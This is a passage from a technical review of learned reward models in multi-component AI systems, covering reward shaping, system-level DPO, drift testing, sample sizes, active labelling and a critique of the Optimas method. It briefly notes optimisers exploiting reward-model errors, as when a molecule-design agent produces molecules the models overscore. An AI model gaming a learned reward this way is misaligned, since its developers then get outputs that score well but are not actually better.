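Suppose a hall has two doors. The left one leads to a room with the goal and the right one to an empty room, and the episode ends in either room. The true reward is 1 for being in the goal room. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 1 for the goal room and 0 everywhere else. With the shaping term added, going through the left door earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and being in the goal room earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The shaping term has moved the whole reward from the room to the door, so a reward function on actions can fit the expert's behaviour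 perfectly by giving 1 for going left. If someone then swaps the doors, that function still gives 1 for going left, even though the left door now leads to the empty room.

| Total reward | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learned reward on actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward on states | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward on actions will walk into the empty room. The rewriter's LRF is wrong in the same way when it still scores terse queries higher after the retriever changes.

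Fu and colleagues prove that a reward on states alone transfers to any new transitions if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, the learned reward must yield an optimal policy in the training environment, and the training environment must link all its states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. These conditions suffice because a reward on states cannot vary with the action, so any shaping it contains must have the same Φ for all the states that can follow a given state. If links join all the states, Φ is the same everywhere and the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove that only a reward on states can be right under every possible set of transitions.

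The condition about links is easy to violate. Suppose the agent must always walk from the hall to a room and back again. The hall is then never an alternative to a room. A bonus of 2 for each visit to the hall would leave the left door as the best choice, so the expert's behaviour cannot rule this bonus out. If the learned reward includes the bonus and someone later allows the agent to wait in the hall, the agent will earn 2 per step by staying there, against an average of 1.5 for going back and forth to the goal, so it will stop going to the goal.

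To learn a reward on states, Fu and colleagues train a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. The classifier's score combines two learned functions, one for the reward and one for the shaping term, and they keep only the reward. In a simulated maze, this was the only method they tested that consistently reached the goal after they moved the wall. They also learned a reward from a four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. Retraining on the learned reward scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy copied from the old robot and 316 for retraining on the true reward, so the learned reward transferred well enough to produce a new way of walking. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when nothing changes, as it did on a simulated running task, where the score fell from 1,840 to 892.

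In the two-door example, the reward on states is 0 in the hall whichever door the agent is about to choose, so it gives no credit for the choice itself. The agent has to go through a door, or have a model of the building, to find out which is better. Similarly, the developer of the question-answering system could score the retrieved passages instead of the query, say by whether they contain the answer. That score would remain valid after a change of retriever. But the developer would have to run the retriever on every candidate query, and the score could still mislead if a new answering model needed a different kind of passage.

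### Training on preferences between whole runs

The most radical choice is to have no local reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference copy of the model. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SysDPO, which extends DPO to systems of several components.

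The first version, SysDPO-Direct, stores pairs of complete runs, including the intermediate outputs, with a label for the run whose final output was better. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its components' outputs, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per component. The score of a run is

S = β × Σ log( pᵢ / pᵢ,ref ),

where pᵢ is the probability that component i gives to its recorded output, pᵢ,ref is the probability under the reference copy, and β sets how strongly preferences should affect the probabilities. The loss is the pairwise loss from before, with S in place of the reward model's score. Because S is a sum, each trainable component can learn from the system-level label even if no gradient passes between components.

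Wang and colleagues tested this on a system in which a language model writes three captions and an image generator draws them, to show, for example, a cat becoming steadily angrier. With both components trained, 73% of the image sequences were in the right order, compared with 65% when only the language model was trained and 38% when only the image generator was. They report 32% for the untrained system, but in their introduction they attribute that figure to a system with a different image generator from the one they trained, so the gain from training is uncertain.

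The drawback is that SysDPO assigns credit imprecisely. Suppose a good query finds the right passage but the answering model misreads it, while a poor query is followed by a lucky guess. SysDPO makes the poor query more probable along with the guess. Such accidents should even out over many pairs, but the data for an LRF deal with them more directly, by averaging several rollouts from the same query. Wang and colleagues' proof that SysDPO-Direct reaches the right optimum also assumes that every possible combination of intermediate and final outputs can occur in the training data.

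These data still become outdated when the system changes. If a terse query won its comparison with the keyword retriever, its run did end better. But training on that stored pair after the switch to the new retriever would still make terse queries more probable, which is now wrong. The effect is the same as target shift in an LRF, although this method has no LRF. A change in the system's structure is worse, because the old runs contain no outputs from a component added later. Wang and colleagues note that different structures require different datasets.

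The image experiment happens to involve changing a component. Wang and colleagues made the preference pairs with one image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and trained the system with another, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training evidently still worked, perhaps because captions that describe a clear progression suit either generator. Without a second set of pairs made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, we can't tell how much the mismatch hurt the results.

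The second version, SysDPO-Sampling, is less affected by component changes. It stores only the inputs and the ranked final outputs, and draws new intermediate outputs from the current components after every update. It then trains the system to make the preferred final output more probable through those intermediate outputs. Because it stores no queries, it can't favor an old query for the results a previous retriever returned, although the stored answers may become unlike anything the system now writes. The developer also needs to know how probable a given final answer is under the current components, which rules out a commercial model that returns only text.

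Wang and colleagues tried this version on two small language models, one of which drafts an answer that the other refines. After joint training, an automatic judge chose the system's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 19.8% of the time, up from 12.8% before training. Training each model separately on the same preferences raised the rate to 16.6%. The gap between joint and separate training is about six of the 193 test questions, so it could be due to chance.

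## Testing a reward model after a change

After replacing the retriever in the question-answering system, the developer can tell from the order of components in the chain that the rewriter's LRF may have become inaccurate, but not by how much. To measure the loss of accuracy, the developer needs new preference pairs labeled using the changed system.

### Running the test

To test an LRF, the developer collects new pairs from the changed system the way Wu and colleagues collect training pairs. The developer runs the system up to the LRF's component, samples two outputs, and labels them by rollouts. One way to get two different outputs is to sample at a high temperature, a setting that makes a language model's outputs more varied. The developer then measures the LRF's ranking accuracy in the changed system, which is the share of pairs where it gives the better output the higher score. It is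 best to take only one pair from each input, since an LRF that misranks one pair of queries for a question will often misrank others for the same question. The sampling method should also be the same as in the earlier test. Very different outputs are easier to rank than similar ones, so a higher temperature alone could raise the measured accuracy.

The developer can often reuse much of an earlier test. Within a single test, components that are not downstream of the scored one run only once per input, because Wu and colleagues hold their outputs fixed during the rollouts. Between tests, anything that happened before the change took effect is still valid:

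| Change | LRF under test | Results to reuse | Parts to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answering model | Rewriter's | Questions, queries, LRF scores, retrieved passages | Answering model |
| New retriever | Rewriter's | Questions, queries, LRF scores | Retriever and answering model |
| New retriever | Answering model's | Questions, queries | Retriever and answering model, with two new answers per question |
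| New rewriter prompt | Rewriter's | Questions | Everything |

In the first two rows, only the old labels need replacing. The old labels are still correct in the last two rows, but reusing the old pairs would only measure the old accuracy again. Repeated rollouts are unnecessary in the third row because the answering model comes last and a program can score each answer directly.

Rollouts produce labels only if a program can compute the global reward, for instance by comparing answers with reference answers. People have to supply the labels when quality is a matter of judgement or the standard of quality has changed. This takes a lot of work for intermediate components, because people can judge a final answer but not a search query. With eight rollouts from each of two queries, someone has to read 16 answers to label one pair of queries.

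A language model can judge most of the test pairs. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, note that automated labels reduce the variance of an estimate but may bias it. Prediction-powered inference corrects this bias by combining many automated labels with a few human ones. Suppose the LRF agrees with the automated judge on 75% of 2,000 pairs. People also label a random 200 of those pairs, and on these the LRF agrees with the judge on 76% and with the people on 71%. The judge's labels overstate the LRF's accuracy by 5 points on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 70%.

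### How noisy the labels are

An average over a few rollouts can put two outputs in the wrong order. Take the narrow and broad queries from the earlier example, which lead to a correct answer with probabilities 0.50 and 0.34 when the retriever returns one passage. With n rollouts from each, the difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of

√( (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.34 × 0.66) / n ).

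The narrow query comes out ahead about 74% of the time with 8 rollouts each and about 91% with 32, according to the normal approximation. This approximation effectively breaks ties at random. An exact calculation for 8 rollouts gives the right order 66% of the time, the wrong order 18% and a tie 16%. If the developer discards the ties, about 79% of the remaining labels are right.

Wrong labels make an LRF look less accurate than it is. If its true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong regardless of whether the LRF ranks the pair correctly, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. If a is 0.78 and every pair is as close as the one above, the measured accuracy is 73% with 32 rollouts per output and 63% with 8. A developer who used 32 rollouts before a change and 8 afterwards would therefore measure a ten-point drop even if the LRF's true accuracy had not changed. The effect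 would be smaller on real test sets, which include easier pairs, but the number of rollouts should stay the same. The average of 78% that Wu and colleagues report is also agreement with labels estimated from rollouts, so the true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

### How many pairs a verdict needs

Let a₀ be the old ranking accuracy and a₁ the new one. The number of pairs needed to detect the difference is approximately

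n = [ ( 1.96 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.84 √(a₁(1 − a₁)) ) / (a₀ − a₁) ]².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 78% to 70%, n is about 220. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, and wrong labels increase that number further because they shrink the measured difference. The last two columns use the error rates calculated above for 32 and 8 rollouts.

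| True accuracy falls from 78% to | Pairs needed, all labels right | 9% of labels wrong | 26% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 870 | 1,470 | 4,970 |
| 70% | 220 | 370 | 1,250 |
| 60% | 46 | 76 | 250 |

The 370 pairs in the middle row take about 24,000 rollouts at 32 per output, and the 1,250 pairs take 20,000 at 8 per output. These totals are similar, so the choice depends mainly on how much compute the upstream components need for each new pair.

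These figures assume that the old accuracy is known exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from a separate test of the same size, each of the two tests needs about 470 pairs, even with perfect labels. If the change was downstream, relabelling the old pairs needs fewer. The LRF's ranking of those pairs cannot have changed, so its accuracy differs only where a label has flipped, and about 170 pairs are enough to detect the fall from 78% to 70%, again with perfect labels.

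Ten or twenty pairs are far too few to test for drift. An LRF whose accuracy is still 78% will rank 14 or fewer of 20 pairs correctly about 27% of the time, so a result of 70% is weak evidence of drift. With 20 pairs, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a fall only if the LRF ranked 11 or fewer correctly. If its true accuracy had fallen to 70%, the test would detect this about 11% of the time. It would miss a fall to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, about a quarter of the time.

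The same 20 pairs can still help update the LRF, because most of the labels are right and training adds them to what the LRF has already learned. Wu and colleagues rely on this when they update their LRFs with a small batch of new pairs after a change. Retraining after a small change may therefore take less effort than proving that retraining is necessary.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so developers would like a cheaper way to detect problems. The simplest is to compare the LRF's scores for current outputs with its scores from before the change. A shift in their average or spread means that the LRF is scoring different inputs or outputs, which is input shift, but the scores may still be accurate. If the average rises while a developer is optimising a component, the outputs may have improved, or the component may be exploiting the LRF's errors.

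Scores can also stay the same while accuracy falls. When the loosened filter cut the accuracy of the answering model's LRF from 80% to 40%, the distribution of its scores would not have changed, because the LRF scored answers only by length and every pair still contained one short and one long answer.

A second signal is how much the scores for the same output vary among several reward models trained on different parts of the data. Models that fit the same training data can extrapolate from it differently, so they tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. However, they may also share a mistake. Three LRFs that had all learned to favor short answers would agree on every explanation request that the filter let through.

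The developer can also measure how far new inputs lie from the training data. One way is to use a language model to represent each input as a list of numbers, then find the distance to the nearest training example. Another is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does no better than chance, it has detected no shift in the inputs. This would have caught the loosened filter, but it would also flag harmless changes, such as a retriever that formats its passages differently.

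Liu and colleagues report in their survey that reward models can lose accuracy when the subject of the questions, their difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. After such a change, the developer should test the new kind of input separately instead of relying on a single overall accuracy figure.

None of these signals can reveal a pure target shift, because they depend only on the inputs, the outputs and the reward models, and a pure target shift changes none of these. An alarm that goes off 5% of the time when nothing has changed will also go off 5% of the time after a pure target shift. Several LRFs trained on the same old labels will all give the old answer with high confidence. Monitoring the global reward does not solve the problem either, since it can rise while an LRF becomes wrong, as in the example where k went from 1 to 25.

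The developer can at least put an upper limit on target shift by running the old and new retrievers on the cached queries. If both return the same passages in the same order for each query in a pair, the correct scores and the label are unchanged. If the results differ for only 5% of the pairs, the accuracy of the rewriter's LRF across all the pairs cannot have fallen by more than 5 points. This works because the retriever gives the same result every time and the answering model has not changed. It doesn't work for a new answering model, because its answers will nearly always differ in wording from the old ones.

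### A reward model that held up

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, compared a reward model with the true reward throughout a training run. Their reward model, built on a 27-billion-parameter language model, estimated the probability that the final answer to a maths problem was correct, without access to the reference answer. They prompted it with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaged the results to remove any bias towards an option's position. They then adjusted the probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The reward model and the adjustment stayed fixed during the run.

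The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller language model. It wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. A program checked every answer against the answer key, but training did not use the results. Throughout the run, the average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers. As a control, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy with the original language model as judge, adjusting its probabilities for the two options in the same way. That judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

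The check was probably precise enough to detect a change of a few hundredths in the gap. The reward model's reported mean squared error of 0.077 implies a random error of about 0.005 in the gap when averaged over ten steps. The actual error is somewhat larger because eight answers share each problem.

Errors can cancel out in a stable average, so the ranking of the answers matters too. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the reward model scored the correct one higher 95.6% of the time. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, it scored that answer highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Training with the reward model raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the gain came from the content of the reward.

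When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed, the reward model went from slightly underestimating the probability that answers were correct to clearly overestimating it. Its average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time. The estimates were also too high for computer code written by other models, where only 74% of the answers with an unadjusted score above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled code answers reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

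The main result comes from one policy, one random seed and a short run on mathematics, and both researchers work for the company that built the reward model. A policy this small may also be poor at finding the much larger reward model's errors. Whether a maths answer is correct does not depend on any other component of the system, so the run could cause input shift but not target shift. The run shows that a fixed reward model can stay accurate while its policy improves, but not that it would stay accurate after someone replaces a retriever.

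The study also makes good use of noisy rollouts. The reward model marked the first wrong step in each of 800 failed solutions, and the policy tried to finish each solution four times from just before that step and four times from just after it. Including the step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%. When the step was chosen at random, the rate was 9.1% before it and 9.7% after. Four attempts are too few to judge a single solution at such low success rates, but averaging over 800 solutions gives a usable result.

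### Choosing which cases to label

Labeling takes almost no work when there is an answer key. In chemistry and engineering, a single true reward may take minutes of simulation, so researchers have had to choose carefully which cases to evaluate. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to design molecules by modifying them step by step. They replaced the true reward with the average prediction of three neural networks trained on different splits of a chemical database. After every 500 rounds of design, they calculated the true values of 400 molecules on which the networks' predictions differed most, added these to the training data and retrained the networks.

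The whole run used about 4,000 true evaluations and 200,000 predictions. For this task, Eberhard and colleagues chose properties that are quick to calculate so they could compare the result with training on the true reward, and the agent did about as well. The agent did worse when they never updated the reward models. When the goal was a standard measure of how drug-like a molecule is, it learned to produce molecules that the models scored too high. The models' training data contained only molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen, and the agent was by then producing much larger ones.

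In another task, the agent could make only five changes to an existing molecule, so it stayed close to the training data. There the fixed reward models did as well as the updated ones, and spot checks showed close agreement with the true values. The fixed models failed only where the agent could move far from the training data, which illustrates input shift.

A third task shows why testing a reward model only on current outputs can miss a problem. The agent adjusted jets of air on a wing to reduce drag, and each simulation took two to three minutes. With a fixed reward model, the agent barely improved on its starting point, even though Eberhard and colleagues report that the model very accurately predicted the drag of the designs it encountered. Testing accuracy on those designs would not have revealed that there were better designs elsewhere that the agent wasn't reaching with the fixed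 model.

Choosing cases by disagreement is useful for retraining but biases a test. Suppose an LRF ranks 55% of pairs correctly in the tenth of cases where several LRFs disagree most, and about 81% in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 78%. A developer who labelled only the disputed pairs would measure 55% and conclude that the LRF had drifted. To avoid this, the developer can label a random sample from each group and weight the two results by the groups' sizes. Choosing by disagreement can also miss errors after a target shift, because the LRFs may agree on exactly the pairs whose labels have flipped. If a new retriever caused the shift, it would be better to label queries for which the old and new retrievers return different passages.

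Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue in *Active Reward Modeling* that a good set of preference pairs should cover many kinds of output and compare outputs whose rewards differ moderately. A label for two equally good outputs is nearly random, and a label for a very unequal pair usually confirms what the model already predicts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Reward Modeling for Expensive-to-Evaluate Systems*, by Su, Zheng and colleagues (2025), describes a simpler method, AdaReMo, which stores the policy's recent outputs and labels them. While the policy trains against a reward model that responds in milliseconds, several evaluators calculate the true rewards of the stored outputs, which takes about 9 to 15 seconds per output in the three tasks that Su and colleagues tried. Every few rounds, AdaReMo trains the reward model further on the new results. The aim is a model that is accurate only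 in the region the policy is currently exploring, which is much easier to learn than the whole reward function.

Su and colleagues found that their reward models stayed accurate for only a short time. They saved the reward model for a molecule-design task after 100, 300 and 500 rounds and tested each version on molecules from different periods. The average error was below 0.8% on molecules from around the same round and above 37.5% on molecules outside the region that the version had learned. The 0.8% figure may be too low, because the test molecules came from the same pool as the training data. Still, an error above 37.5% shows that a reward model can become useless within a single training run, even though the true reward never changes. Errors rose whenever the model and the molecules came from different periods, so a developer who restores an old policy should also restore its reward model.

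How often to update the model depends on how quickly labels arrive. When Su and colleagues updated it after every round, there were too few new evaluations to learn from, and the policy had still not converged after 300 rounds. Waiting too long lowered performance by 5.7%, because the policy was training against an outdated model. Between updates, they corrected the model's predictions with a rough version of the true evaluation that took less compute. In an epidemic-control task, for example, the rough version averaged 3 simulations instead of 20. A developer could do something similar for an LRF by running two or three rollouts on some of the outputs it scores. That is too few to label a single pair reliably, but enough to reveal a large error over many pairs.

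## Retraining in small steps after each change: the Optimas method

Testing the rewriter's LRF properly after a change can take hundreds of new preference pairs, and full retraining takes a complete new dataset. Wu and colleagues try to avoid both with Optimas, which collects a few preference pairs from the changed system and continues training the existing LRF on them. They call this incremental retraining "adaptation."

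### How the method works

The LRFs of a system share most of their weights. A language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, reads a component's input and output as a single text and turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each component has its own head, a small set of weights that combines those numbers into a score:

r_k(x, y) = h_k( φ(x, y) ),

where φ is the shared language model (the backbone) and h_k is the head for component k. One backbone takes far less memory than a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each component. Wu and colleagues save more memory by training with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones.

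Because the heads share a backbone, an update for one component that changes the backbone also changes the embeddings that all the other heads receive. Training on ten new pairs of search queries could then alter the scores of the answering model's outputs, for better or worse. Wu and colleagues write their algorithm as if each LRF had its own parameters, so it doesn't account for this effect.

Before optimising anything, the developer collects preference pairs for every component under the starting configuration and trains the LRFs to convergence. Wu and colleagues allow up to 25 passes over the data but stop early if the loss on held-out pairs no longer improves. After that, each round of their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

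1. Pick one component at random.
2. Collect a small batch of new preference pairs for that component from the current system, and train its LRF further on them.
3. Look for a configuration of the component whose outputs the LRF scores higher.
4. Run the system on some validation examples with the new configuration, and keep the change only if the global reward is higher than before.

The paper's conclusion mentions a "gap-based heuristic" for choosing the component instead of picking one at random. The search in step 3 depends on what the developer can adjust. For a prompt, an optimisation program compares a few candidates (three by default) and picks the one with the highest average local reward. For a trainable model, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO adjusts the weights to earn higher local rewards. For numerical settings and choices of model, the developer samples from the options,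 favouring those with higher local rewards.

By default, step 2 uses 20 new inputs. The developer can also add preference pairs from earlier rounds, stored in a buffer, to make training more stable.

The list follows the third version of the preprint, where Wu and colleagues adapt the chosen component's LRF before optimising the component. In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they adapt after an accepted change. Suppose one round raises the retriever's k from 1 to 25 and the next round picks the rewriter. In the preprint's order, new pairs labelled at k = 25 correct the rewriter's LRF just before the search for a better prompt. The other LRFs may be out of date, but the method doesn't use their scores until it picks their components.

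In the newer order, the developer doesn't need a new batch when a change fails the validation check. But updating only the changed component's LRF is then not enough. A larger k causes target shift in the rewriter's LRF, so that LRF needs new pairs too. Wu and colleagues probably update all the LRFs, since they list new pairs "per component" for every adaptation.

### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues compared Optimas with four other ways of improving a compound system. DSPy searches for better instructions and worked examples for the prompts. TextGrad has a language model criticise the outputs and uses the criticism to revise the prompts. LLMSelector chooses which language model each component should use, so it applied only to the medical system, PubMedQA. Hierarchical behaviour cloning (HBC) trains components to produce outputs like those that led to high global rewards.

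The table gives the global reward on the test set, multiplied by 100. For Amazon and PubMedQA, the reward is the share of correct predictions, and for BigCodeBench it is the share of programs that pass their tests. For HotpotQA it is the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and for STaRK-Prime it is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item.

| System | What Optimas adjusted | Test examples | Unoptimised | Best other method | Optimas | LRF ranking accuracy |
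|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product recommendation) | Weights of two small models, one prompt | 99 | 21.2 | 21.6 (HBC) | 24.2 | 85% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | Two choices of model, two prompts | 500 | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 | 65% |
| STaRK-Prime (biomedical search) | Two prompts, weights for combining scores | 96 | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 77% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | Four prompts, number of passages | 100 | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 72% |
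| BigCodeBench (writing code) | Three prompts | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 | 91% |

Optimas had the highest score on every system. Wu and colleagues report an average lead of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two systems they did not use the highest competing score. On Amazon they used the unoptimised system's score, although HBC's was slightly higher, and on BigCodeBench they used TextGrad's score, although the unoptimised system's was higher. Using the highest competing score for every system gives an average lead of 11.0%.

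The small test sets are a bigger concern. On Amazon, the gain over the unoptimised system is three more correct predictions out of 99, and on BigCodeBench it is fewer than two tasks out of 70. The gains on the other three systems are much larger, between 10 and 17 points. On PubMedQA, most of the gain probably came from choosing better language models, because LLMSelector only chooses models and came within 1.2 points of Optimas. However, LLMSelector needed 2,800 system runs, compared with 520 for Optimas.

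HBC is the most informative baseline for judging the LRFs, since Wu and colleagues gave it the same preference pairs as the LRFs. It scored a component's output by its similarity to the preferred output for the same input. On HotpotQA, HBC lowered the global reward from 33.8 to 21.2, while Optimas raised it to 50.5. An LRF evidently learns something from the pairs that similarity doesn't capture.

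Wu and colleagues also report an average improvement of 41.7% on validation examples during optimisation. That figure is too optimistic because they used the same examples to decide which changes to keep, and some changes did well by luck. On the test sets, the average improvement over the unoptimised systems was 23%, and at most two of the five systems improved by more than 31%.

The prompted GPT-4o judge did no better than guessing on average. Its ranking accuracy was lowest on code, at 42%, where the LRFs were most accurate. Across systems, higher LRF accuracy did not go with larger gains. BigCodeBench had the most accurate LRFs but the smallest gain, while PubMedQA had the least accurate LRFs and gained nearly 12 points. This comparison isn't a good test of whether accuracy matters, because some systems have more room for improvement than others.

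Wu and colleagues therefore ran a better test within single systems. They took one component from the Amazon system and one from the HotpotQA system, trained several LRFs of different ranking accuracy for each, and used each LRF for a single step of optimisation. The more accurate LRFs produced larger gains in global reward, while the least accurate produced almost no gain or a loss. For example, when they used an LRF to improve the prompt of HotpotQA's answering model, the average local reward rose from 0.17 to 0.22 and the global reward from 0.32 to 0.36.

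This is the paper's best evidence that a loss of ranking accuracy does harm, but it may understate the harm from drift. The errors of the less accurate LRFs in the experiment were presumably scattered across many kinds of output, and scattered errors partly cancel out when the developer averages the local reward over many inputs. An LRF that has drifted is wrong about particular kinds of output. If it scores a whole class of outputs too high, optimisation will move the component towards that class.

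### What the runs cost

Wu and colleagues break down the number of full-system runs used for the Amazon system, which has three components in a chain. The first analyses the user's past behaviour, the second profiles the candidate products, and the third picks a product.

| Purpose | Calculation | System runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of the LRFs | 60 pairs × 2 runs | 120 |
| Five adaptations | 5 × 10 pairs × 2 runs | 100 |
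| Seven validation checks | 7 × 20 inputs × 2/3 | 93 |
| Total | | 313 |

The factor is 2/3 because a check can reuse the stored outputs of components upstream of the change. If the three components use the same amount of compute, a check takes a full run per input after a change to the first component, two thirds of a run after a change to the second, and one third after a change to the last.

By this count, the initial training took 120 runs and each adaptation took 20. Repeating the initial training after each of the five changes would have taken 600 runs instead of 100, and this saving is the reason to retrain incrementally.

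This count is probably too low. Wu and colleagues state that they collected 60 initial pairs and 10 new pairs per component, but the calculation covers only one of the three components. Two runs on one input give a preference pair for the first component but not for the second, which receives a different input in each run. To get a pair for the second component, the developer has to run it again on one of those inputs and then run the last component. A pair for the last component takes one more call. One pair for each component therefore takes at least two calls of the first, three of the second and four of the last, which is nine calls or three full runs. The total is then 60 × 3 + 50 × 3 + 93, or 423 runs.

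Even this allows only one rollout per output, although the label should be an average over several. With four rollouts per output and as much reuse as possible, one pair for each component takes 24 calls, or eight full runs, and the total is 973. Alternatively, "per component" may be a mistake. If there were 60 pairs in all, the stated figure could be about right, but each LRF would have had an average of 20 pairs for its initial training and about three for each adaptation.

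The difference matters because Wu and colleagues set out to compare the methods using similar resources. They count 320 runs for TextGrad and 240 for DSPy on this system. Those methods adjusted only the last component's prompt, while Optimas also trained the weights of the other two, so some of its lead may come from having more to adjust. The run count leaves out the PPO training, which they estimate took 6 GPU-hours.

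Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, criticise Optimas for the resources that its labelled data and additional reward models require. This is partly fair, because 220 of the 313 runs on Amazon were used to make preference pairs, though the labels came from running the system, not from human annotators. The *TextResNet* method builds on TextGrad and trains no reward model. When a final answer is wrong, a language model works backwards through the components and judges which one was at fault. If the retriever found the right passage and the answering model misread it, only the answering model's prompt should change. If the passage was wrong and the answering model followed it correctly, the feedback should go to the retriever.

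A method like this has no LRF to go out of date, because each criticism starts from a fresh run of the current system. It depends instead on a language model's ability to find the cause of an error by reading. Huang and colleagues tested the method on four of the five benchmarks. Their results are not an independent check of the earlier experiments, because they appear to have copied the HBC figures from Wu and colleagues. The figures match to the second decimal place on all four benchmarks, including the uncertainties.

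### Does the adaptation help?

The results so far concern Optimas as a whole. To study adaptation, Wu and colleagues varied the number of new inputs from which they collected preference pairs in the HotpotQA system:

| New inputs per adaptation | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final F1 | 0.277 | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.253 |

They conclude that performance improves up to about 20 inputs and then levels off or declines slightly. The differences are too small to support this. The results have no error bars, and another experiment on the same system suggests that chance variation is large:

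| Candidate prompts per step | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final F1 | 0.282 | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.241 |

Five candidates scored much worse than both three and seven, for no obvious reason. If that drop is noise, then noise can change a score by almost 0.1, far more than the whole range of 0.029 in the first table. The choice of test questions adds uncertainty, since with 100 questions and an average F1 of 0.27, the standard error of the average can be as high as 0.044. The decline at 30 and 40 inputs is probably noise as well, because more labels from the current system are unlikely to make an LRF worse.

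All eight scores are also below the 0.338 that the unoptimised HotpotQA system scored in the main experiment, and far below the 0.505 that Optimas reached there. Wu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have used a reduced version of the system to save runs. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about the full system.

The ICLR version includes no run in which the LRFs stay frozen after their initial training, so we cannot tell how much worse Optimas would do without adaptation. It also does not report the ranking accuracy of any LRF just after a change, or after the adaptation that followed.

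The good final scores don't fill this gap. The validation check rejects most harmful changes, so a system can improve even if its LRFs are poor. Suppose one of three candidate prompts is better than the current one and the LRF picks among them at random. The developer still has a one-in-three chance of finding the better prompt in each round, and the check will usually reject the others. An LRF that had drifted from 72% accuracy to 65% would do better than chance. The published experiments therefore don't establish whether adaptation was essential or added little to the initial training and the validation check.

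A study of how much data an LRF needs provides some indirect support. Wu and colleagues trained LRFs for HotpotQA on different fractions of the available pairs. Ranking accuracy was 65.5% with an eighth of the data, 67.2% with a quarter and about 70.7% with all of it. An eighth of the data was enough for three quarters of the improvement over guessing, so a small dataset can teach an LRF a good deal. But these LRFs all learned from pairs produced by one configuration, whereas an LRF that needs adapting starts with preferences that fitted the old system. The study doesn't show how many new pairs it takes to reverse those preferences.

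### Old pairs in the buffer

It is hard to decide whether to mix old pairs into the new batch. Wu and colleagues describe the buffer as optional and report no comparison of Optimas with and without it. Under input shift, the old pairs still have correct labels. For example, if the developer gives the rewriter a new prompt that makes it write longer queries, the 60 pairs from the initial training remain correct and keep the LRF from overfitting to the 10 new ones.

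The same buffer can keep the LRF inaccurate after a downstream change. Suppose 18 of the 60 old pairs compare a terse query with a full sentence. The terse query was better in all 18, but with the new retriever the full sentence is better in all of them. The other 42 pairs are unaffected. The developer collects 10 new pairs, of which 3 compare these two styles, the same proportion as before. For simplicity, assume the LRF can learn only one general preference between the two styles.

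The mixed data then contain 21 such pairs, with the terse query labelled better in 18 and the full sentence in 3. The pairwise loss is lowest when σ(d) = 18/21, where d is the terse query's score minus the full sentence's. This gives d = ln(18/3), or about 1.79, so the retrained LRF still scores terse queries higher, and adaptation has not changed which query is chosen.

Each further adaptation adds about three pairs with the new preference. If the buffer keeps all the old pairs, then after five adaptations, the number run on Amazon, it holds 15 of these and 18 outdated ones. The preference reverses only with the seventh batch, when the developer has collected 70 new pairs, more than the initial training used. The developer could speed this up by counting each new pair more than six times as heavily as an old one. But the usual formula for importance weights doesn't produce such a factor,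 since it gives every pair a weight of 1 after a pure target shift.

Discarding the buffer has drawbacks too, since three pairs are little evidence, particularly when labels are noisy. If each label has a 26% chance of being wrong, as for the close pairs with eight rollouts in the earlier example, at least two of the three are wrong 17% of the time. Training only on the new batch could also make the LRF less accurate on the 42 pairs whose labels are still correct.

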